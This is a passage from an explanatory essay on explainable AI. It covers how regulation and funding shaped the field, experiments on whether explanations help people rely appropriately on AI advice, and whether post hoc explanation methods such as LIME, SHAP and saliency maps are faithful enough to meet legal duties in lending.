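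A commercial product followed. The American credit bureau Equifax began using machine learning for credit scores in 2015, according to its paper *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach*, after finding that the models could predict defaults better and still provide reasons for refusing a customer. Equifax constrains its NeuroDecision networks during training so that a given change, such as another missed payment, can move the score in only one direction. The reasons for a refusal then come from the scoring model itself. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compares this approach with using a second model, or proxy, to imitate the first, and reports that the proxy gave illogical explanations that would mislead consumers.

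Equifax has a commercial interest in describing its models as explainable, so lenders should want independent tests before believing this claim. But the legal duty clearly affected the model's design. Equifax restricted the model so that it could give lawful reasons, whereas a post hoc method would have left the model unchanged.

Regulation can also create demand indirectly. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in a widely cited survey of XAI, say the gap between research and business exists partly because strictly regulated sectors, such as banking and health, hesitate to adopt methods that could put their assets at risk. A company that sells software to banks then has a reason to offer explanations even if no law requires them for that product. The motives for general toolkits are similarly mixed. Microsoft's documentation for InterpretML lists several uses, including regulatory compliance,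 debugging and checking for unfairness.

### Who paid for the work

LIME had military funding. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two US Office of Naval Research awards, whose numbers date them to 2013, and support from TerraSwarm, a research centre that DARPA helped to fund through a semiconductor programme. Nothing in the acknowledgements suggests that the military had asked for explanations. Defence agencies pay for a lot of American computer science, so a grant from one is weak evidence of a military purpose. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society funded SHAP.

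Researchers in a DARPA programme had already developed a framework called Explainable Expert Systems by 1991, according to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020). DARPA's later programme did not invent the field either, since it started with LIME as one of its examples. But it paid eleven teams for four years and deserves credit for much of the research that followed, including user studies with thousands of people that few university groups could have afforded.

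European funding changed after the GDPR. In 2013, a European Research Council grant for visual recognition funded Simonyan and colleagues' work on saliency maps. In 2019 the same council began funding a project called XAI, led by the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti. The project's plan included a legal and ethical framework covering the GDPR's provisions on explanation. In 2020 the EU's Horizon 2020 programme started funding TAILOR, a research network with "Trustworthy AI" in its full title. Policy was by then directing money towards explanation, but LIME, SHAP and the other main methods already existed.

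### What publication counts can show

Several surveys credit governments with the field's growth because publications rose after governments acted. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub, which reproduces text from *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the growth to DARPA's funding in early 2017, China's national AI plan in mid-2017 and the GDPR, which it places in mid-2018, two years after the EU adopted and published it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) likewise links an increase in work on explainable agents and robots to the GDPR and to general pressure for explainability. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says only that a shift towards XAI around 2018 "coincides" with the regulation. It also finds many medical terms in recent papers on counterfactuals, so researchers seem to have used the method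 largely for other purposes, although it was designed with the GDPR in mind.

The number of XAI papers may have risen for other reasons. Machine learning as a whole was growing quickly in these years. If papers on XAI rise from 100 to 400 while papers on machine learning rise from 10,000 to 40,000, XAI's share stays at 1 per cent, and the growth of machine learning is enough to account for the increase. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) names deep learning as the catalyst for XAI, which would account for growth in countries that the GDPR does not reach. None of the surveys above separates these influences, for instance by comparing European researchers with others.

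Publication also takes time. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady increase from 2016 with a marked jump in 2018. The jump was especially large at NeurIPS, the conference with the most papers. Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS in May for a meeting in December, so they had written the 2018 papers before the GDPR began to apply. They may have been anticipating the regulation or responding to its adoption in 2016, but they could not have been responding to its enforcement.

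*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. The total grew from year to year, mainly because of computer science. Outside computer science, growth was greatest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Those are the years when the GDPR was adopted, the GDPR began to apply and the AI Act was proposed, but regulation may not explain the growth. Medicine had the same three spikes, and medical researchers had other reasons to work on AI in 2021, during the pandemic. If the law had mainly prompted people to invent methods, we would also expect the spikes in computer science, where most of the inventors work. A rise in other fields fits better with people applying methods that had recently become available as free software.

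Jacovi also counted which law papers the computer scientists cited. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, received 44.4 per cent of these citations, and the next two papers received 7.4 per cent each. The percentages are consistent with a total of 54 citations, from a collection of thousands of papers. Few computer scientists seem to have read much law. *Accountable Algorithms* argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It proposes other technical ways to check that a system follows the rules, and isn't mainly about explanation.

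These figures understate the law's influence, however, because the database sometimes lists papers under odd fields. Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the "right to explanation" is under mathematics, where it is among the papers that mathematical XAI research cites most. A rejoinder to ProPublica's COMPAS story is under psychology. Jacovi also warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and authors who use the field's current vocabulary. A citation shows that someone knew about a paper, but not that the paper changed what they worked on.

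Some of the apparent growth in explainable AI after 2016 came from researchers putting a new name on a kind of work they were already doing. The title and abstract of Baehrens and colleagues' paper, one of the field's founding papers, contain none of the 20 search terms that Jacovi used, such as "explainability" and "feature attribution", so a keyword search would miss it. (Jacovi added other papers through reading lists and citations.) *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that people generally attribute the term XAI to DARPA, although Michael van Lent and colleagues had used it in 2004 for a military training game. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites an earlier survey for the claim that DARPA made the term popular.

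Newer studies do not settle the question. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed 1,521 papers and found few before 2018, a steep increase after 2020 and a peak in 2023 and 2024. They attribute the trend mostly to the spread of AI into essential uses, but do not test this. Their sample begins in 2016, so it cannot show what the field looked like before the GDPR. They also cite a larger study of 13,961 records, in which publications increased by about 62 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Growth that fast, six years after the GDPR began to apply, is probably due more to the general boom in AI than to that law.

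### From research into policy

Influence also ran from researchers to policymakers. *MAIR* (2021) describes a system that searched 196 policy documents for references to more than 164,000 AI papers. The search found that 37 documents cited AI research, and that seven of those cited a total of 16 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. These 16 papers tended to be influential, with a combined score for importance in the citation network much higher than that of papers picked at random from the same period.

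Seven documents out of 196 is not many, but the method misses a lot. It covers only papers on the preprint server that most AI researchers use, and it relies on databases that people update by hand. Laws rarely cite research, and a legislator may learn about explanation methods from an adviser or a hearing without ever referring to a paper. *MAIR* counts only references from policy to research, so it cannot measure the influence of regulation on researchers. Its comparison of vocabulary suggests that policymakers and researchers had different concerns. Policy documents mentioned drivers and vehicles far more often, while the research papers were about models, features and explanations.

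Some policy texts show the influence of research without citing it. The EU's expert group included XAI among its technical methods for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the American CFPB warned lenders in 2022 that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Both relied on researchers having already developed such methods. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice suggested that telling people how different data would have changed a score might be enough of an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something very similar eight years earlier, though the judges may not have got the idea from them.

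### Reasons that do not depend on regulation

Much current work would probably continue if every legal duty to explain disappeared. *Sparks of Explainability* gives the example of the French railway company SNCF, whose engineers need to know why a model for autonomous trains misinterprets sensor data. A company would want to know this even without the safety laws that apply to trains.

The US AI Action Plan recommends research on AI interpretability, control and robustness against attack, although the administration that wrote it opposes most regulation of AI.

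AI companies also have safety reasons to understand their own products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to examine models' internal workings to detect deception and other dangerous tendencies that ordinary tests might miss. He mentions the law briefly, as an obstacle to using opaque models for mortgage decisions that lenders must explain.

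## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on AI?

Explanations often make people follow an AI system's advice more, whether it is right or wrong. In most experiments, explanations have not helped people spot the system's mistakes, and a plain confidence score has usually worked about as well as an explanation. The main exceptions are tasks in which an explanation lets people check an answer more quickly than they could work it out themselves. Reviewing loans is not such a task, because no explanation of a score can prove that an applicant will repay.

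### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on XAI do not report a test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, tested their method on people.

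The true share is probably much higher, because the search missed papers that describe their tests in other words. It would have missed *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a well-known experiment that recruited 1,626 people, because the abstract uses the phrase "user studies", which was not one of the search phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested a method on users.

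Even among the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts mentioned human testing or feedback, 46 per cent included no such test. Many of the tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. In others, researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. Neither question tests whether an explanation would help anyone make better decisions.

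### Measuring who switches and who resists

A person's total score can rise just because she follows the AI more often. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people decide before and after they see the AI's advice, and calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first reject wrong advice. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

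In the example of 100 loan files, only the model is right on 22 and only the reviewer is right on 12. The table shows what might happen if the bank added explanations. The numbers are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the model's right answer | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Resists the model's wrong answer | 8 of 12 (67%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
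| Follows the model when they disagree | 18 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Right in all, including 58 both get right | 80 | 81 |

If *s* is the switching rate and *r* the resistance rate, the number of correct decisions is

58 + 22*s* + 12*r*

With explanations, the reviewer gains six files and loses five. She relies on the model far more, and her accuracy barely moves.

The two rates also show whether she can tell good advice from bad. A reviewer who follows the model in a random share *a* of the disputed files has a switching rate of *a* and a resistance rate of 1 − *a*, which add up to 1. A sum above 1 is a sign of judgement. Here the sum falls from 1.30 to 1.16, so she has lost about half of her judgement even though her score has improved.

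Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. By that definition, the reviewer relies appropriately only when she has explanations, because she then scores 81 and the model alone scores 80. But with explanations she also accepts nine errors that she would have avoided on her own, up from four without them. If those errors are loans to people who default, the bank may well prefer her decisions without explanations, even though she scored 80.

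In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only a text classifier's advice, and the other half also saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced the classifier. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time overall, but the researchers picked 16 reviews, half of which it had got wrong. The highlights raised the switching rate from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. The resistance rate fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the explanations had reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant.

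This result is one of the more encouraging for feature attribution, but it is modest. Without highlights, people followed right advice in 29.6 per cent of disputed cases and wrong advice in 28.1 per cent, so they mostly kept their own answers. With highlights, the figures rose to 38.9 and 30.6 per cent, which suggests slightly better judgement. Final accuracy was only 56.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

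*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two rates and found a pattern much closer to the invented one. Explanations that included examples raised the switching rate compared with explanations that only listed features, and lowered the resistance rate compared with no explanation. Each effect could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

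### Seeing how a model works

LIME's highlights are post hoc, so they may fail because they misdescribe the model. If that were the main problem, people should do better with a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The simple version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A longer version used eight facts about the apartment.

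In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, although following it would have improved their estimates. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the error, which was adding $350,000 per bathroom.

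The second experiment used lower prices, in case New York's had confused people, and gave the same result. In the third, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

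The participants understood the model better but did not use it better. DARPA had listed these two outcomes, the user's mental model and the user's performance, as separate measures of an explanation. The participants received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy, so they had little reason to study a formula. Still, a one-line warning made them notice a large error, which a faithful and simple explanation had failed to do.

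Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI, a language model called RoBERTa, was about as accurate as people, because a team of a person and an AI can hardly beat the AI alone if the AI is much better. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers.

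On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights of the words behind the AI's answer got 88 per cent. In all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's answer and confidence. This included explanations that the researchers wrote or selected to test whether better quality would help.

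The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people corrected the AI's mistakes somewhat more often when they saw explanations. Most people working alone had found the book reviews easy, so participants may have learned to ignore an AI that was visibly wrong.

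The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To correct such an answer, a person also has to know the right one.

### The effort of checking

People may ignore the content of explanations because reading each one takes effort. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that correctly identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to request the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or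 wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first reduced overreliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than people without an AI. Total accuracy did not improve, which implies that people used the AI slightly less when it was right. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it could not measure what the explanations contributed.

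Participants found the designs that made them think first to be more complex. The people who trusted the AI most, or most liked the design they were using, tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could therefore easily pick the one that leads to the most overreliance. The benefits also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose the best replacement in 11 per cent of meals with the thinking-first designs and 2 per cent without. For everyone else, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

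A bank could apply the idea by having its reviewers record a decision before they see the score. That would go further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose only requirement on automation bias is that overseers can stay aware of it. But a reviewer with 200 files to clear would need more time, and the experiment suggests that reducing one kind of error may increase the other.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. People can do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking, and they weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

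The researchers tested this with 731 people, using mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no difference on small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, because people could easily solve them themselves, and no clear difference on medium ones. On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis found that they were also more accurate overall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did not reduce overreliance at any maze size.

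In a small follow-up, the part of the path beyond an illegal crossing turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but the researchers built the explanations to make every error visible, and a model that scores loans will not mark its mistakes this way.

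### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who also worked on the experiment with beer reviews, developed this idea into a general argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the cases where explanations help to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished map.

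Most XAI methods show what influenced an AI's answer, but don't give the reader a way to verify it. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader learns what influenced the AI, while the rest of the review may call the film terrible. The AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one, so the reader can't tell whether the answer is correct just by judging the reason.

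Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with the AI did better than either alone.

| | Number of results | Team beat both person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not | 24 | 3, all equally good without explanations |

The fit may look better than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and there were only five successes. The category is also hard for others to apply, because written reasons appear on both sides of the table.

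The experiments described above support part of the argument. A formula for apartment prices shows how the model reached a figure but not whether the figure is right, and it did not improve people's estimates. The highlighted paths let people check an exit, and they helped on large mazes but not on small ones, even though people could check the path just as well on both. Whether an explanation helps depends on how much effort it saves compared with doing the task. Fok and Weld accept this when they describe verification as a matter of degree.

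The theory has more difficulty explaining the results for meals. The explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and its errors came from missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Participants could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed that rice, for example, had been left off the list. In most cases they followed the wrong advice anyway. So being able to verify an answer is not enough if people have no reason to try.

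Explanations can also help without showing whether the AI's answer is correct. The warning about unusual apartments showed people where to be careful, even though it did not give them the right price. In DARPA's *StarCraft II* study, players learned the conditions under which their AI helper failed and used it better afterwards. Both cases involved a weakness that people could recognise in advance. A bank could similarly tell its reviewer that the model does badly on self-employed applicants.

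Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Suppose an AI guesses the exit of a maze and a separate program draws a legal path to it. The path proves that the exit is right, even though the AI didn't find it that way. This reasoning works only where a proof exists. When nobody can verify an answer, as with a loan decision, an unfaithful explanation misleads the reviewer about the model and leaves them no other basis for judging the answer.

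### Explanations from language models

Chatbots often explain their answers, usually by adding supporting details. These details may have little to do with how the model produced the answer, and people often read them as arguments for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched people think aloud as they answered factual questions with a chatbot's help, then ran a preregistered controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

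Both exceptions fit the verification argument. A source gives the reader something outside the model to check, and a contradiction shows that at least part of the explanation is wrong. A more fluent model could therefore do harm if its wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves but were still wrong.

People may use the evidence behind an AI's recommendations only if they already distrust the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying on the AI more were also more likely to follow its recommendations, though this accounted for only about 18 per cent of the differences between people. Those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, but one participant described distrust as the reason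 for checking, writing, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Adding evidence may therefore do little to help the users who most need it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials, isolated the effect of plain-language explanations. The explanations raised the share of trials in which people relied appropriately on the AI by 2.1 percentage points when it gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But when the advice was wrong, people rightly overrode it in 37.7 per cent of trials with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

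### When the AI is much better than its user

How good the AI is compared with its user seems to matter more than whether it explains itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average with the AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

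An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with an AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

The table shows the pattern in individual experiments. The figures for income and apartment prices come from Bansal and colleagues' review of earlier work, those for beer reviews come from their own experiment, and the rest come from Vaccaro and colleagues.

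| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Predicting who has a high income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones have little basis for choosing between the AI's judgement and their own. Earlier researchers often reported that explanations improved people's decisions in tasks like the last three, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI would have done better still alone. The explanations may have improved decisions only by leading people to overrule the AI less often.

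Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations may still help in some cases. The experiments varied enormously in their tasks and designs, and an average over all of them can hide a benefit in the few where people could verify the answer. But the result counts against the expectation that adding an explanation will generally improve decisions, and Schoeffer and colleagues likewise write that such aids have "rarely produced the expected benefits".

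#### Professionals

Most of these studies used online workers or students, and a loan officer or doctor might make better use of an explanation. However, the meta-analysis included experiments on doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference to the results. In one medical study in Bansal and colleagues' review, doctors predicted which patients would develop hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. They predicted much better with an AI that explained its predictions (AUC 0.78) than alone (0.66), but the AI alone did slightly better still (0.81).

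Studies of professionals are often small. Suh and colleagues found several papers that tested a method on only two or three experts. Experts who help design an explanation can also be badly overconfident about how well they understand it. An expert may know things that the model's data leave out, such as a patient's appearance or an applicant's new job. A test that gives the person and the AI the same facts doesn't measure the value of this extra knowledge.

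#### Older experiments and stronger systems

Many of the AI systems in these experiments were simulated or are now old. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used linear regression, Schemmer and colleagues used a type of classifier that predates modern language models, and the experiments with meals and mazes used simulated AIs. RoBERTa answered 65 per cent of the law school questions correctly, about the same as the participants, and current language models do far better. Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI together beat either alone, but this depended on the two being about equally accurate and would probably not hold for the same questions today.

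The findings about how people react to a wrong answer with a convincing explanation have held up better. They depend more on people than on the technology, and the language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with them. Stronger systems change how much each reaction can help or hurt. Suppose the bank installs a model that is right in 98 of the 100 files, and the reviewer would have been right in one of the two that it gets wrong. If she overrides the model only in that file, the total rises to 99. If she also overrides it in five files where it was right, the total falls to 94.

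To improve on this model, she should override it only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The model is wrong in 2 per cent of files on average, so she needs evidence that an error in a particular file is more than 25 times as likely as usual. A payslip showing that the model used the wrong income may be enough, but a list of weights that looks slightly odd is far too weak.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether each answer turned out to be right. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper and get the same prediction, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual measures, following the model was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though the reviewer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the reviewer follows either her own judgment or the model's, whichever is more likely to be right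 given what she can know at the time. This standard is fairer to the reviewer but harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how accurate both she and the model are on each type of file.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence scores and more into dividing the work between people and AI. For instance, the model might decide routine applications while the reviewer checks documents and calls employers. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

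## Are the explanations accurate enough for what the law asks?

An explanation that doesn't improve a loan reviewer's judgement can still matter to the applicant, who needs an accurate account of why the bank refused her. US credit law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, and the EU's Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. An interpretable model can satisfy both requirements because people can see the reasons in its calculation. Post hoc methods are less dependable. Some give explanations that hardly change when the model does, and the better ones answer narrow technical questions that applicants and judges can easily mistake for broader ones.

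### Maps that stayed the same when the model changed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested image explanations by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map of what influenced it should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomized.

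In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. The networks gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. A simple edge detector, which uses no network and no training data, produces very similar pictures.

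The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after the researchers had randomised several layers of the model, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions was lost almost at once. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

The finding casts doubt on some earlier evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues showed online workers Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps from two networks, and the workers picked out the more reliable network. But the two networks had different designs, so the workers may have been responding to the design rather than to anything the networks had learned.

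Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned the tests themselves in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that random noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its processing intact. If the lower layers don't detect the grass in a photograph, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. When they covered the highlighted parts of an image and measured how far the network's output fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradients that had passed the original test.

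*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the sanity check.

A randomisation test can therefore show that a method ignores the model in a particular use, but passing is weak evidence that its explanations are accurate, because noise passes too. A hospital that wants to use heat maps would have to run both kinds of test on its own network and scans.

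### One prediction, several explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one method found that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal and another found that it had made refusal less likely.

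Krishna and colleagues turned such complaints into measures of how much two explanations agree. Suppose LIME ranks an applicant's three most important facts as debt, missed payments and income, and SHAP ranks them as debt, income and time in job. The lists share two facts out of three, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only debt is in the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

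They compared six methods on several kinds of model. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on credit data with 20 inputs, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

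In 86 per cent of responses to a survey with pairs of conflicting explanations, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. In the bank's simple loan formula, LIME gives income a weight of +1 because more income raises the score, while SHAP gives the same applicant's income −5 because she earns less than average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices such as the baseline or what it means for an input to be absent, and they want researchers to report these choices along with the result. A refused applicant who is told only "income" can't tell whether the bank means that more income would raise her score or that she earns less than average.

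Some disagreements have more worrying causes, such as how the data represent a person's age. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced people's exact ages with age bands before explaining its predictions. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Yet depending on the conditions, between 45 and 94 per cent of people had a large change in their SHAP contributions while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers repeated the same calculation. A programmer might decide to group ages without consulting a lawyer, and that decision can change the reasons a lender reports.

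*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A bank that did this would send applicants more consistent letters, but the methods can still agree on a misleading explanation.

### What does it mean for a reason to be faithful?

People who know exactly how a model works can still disagree about which reason is the most faithful. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 60 per cent if she has missed any card or loan payments, and adds 30 percentage points if she has high debt. For an applicant who has missed both kinds of payment and has high debt, the model puts the risk at 90 per cent. The bank may give her one reason.

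| Reason given | Risk if this were her only problem | Risk if she fixed only this |
|---|---|---|
| Missed card payments | 60% | 90% |
| High debt | 30% | 60% |

Two common measures of faithfulness correspond to the columns. If *s*(*x*) is the model's output for the applicant and *R* is the reason given, then

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(everything except *R*)

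Missed card payments score better than high debt on sufficiency (30 points against 60, where lower is better). High debt scores better on comprehensiveness (30 points against 0, where higher is better), because the missed loan payments still count against her when the missed card payments are removed. With an applicant who has none of these problems as the baseline, SHAP would give 30 points each to the card payments, the loan payments and the debt.

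*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between several standard measures. It argues that the measures are not different estimates of one true quantity. An explanation can only be accurate relative to what it claims, and a list of important facts does not by itself make a definite claim. Someone has to decide whether "high debt" means that debt alone would have led to refusal, that less debt would have helped, or something else.

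The law settles part of this. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, US lenders must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and may not leave out a principal reason. A 2026 rule change removed the regulation's effects test, under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group more, but kept the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues add that this duty has two purposes. To deter discrimination, the notice must name the factors the model used, and to help applicants improve, it must give a reason they can act on. Card arrears alone would not be such a reason for our applicant, because she would gain nothing by clearing only those.

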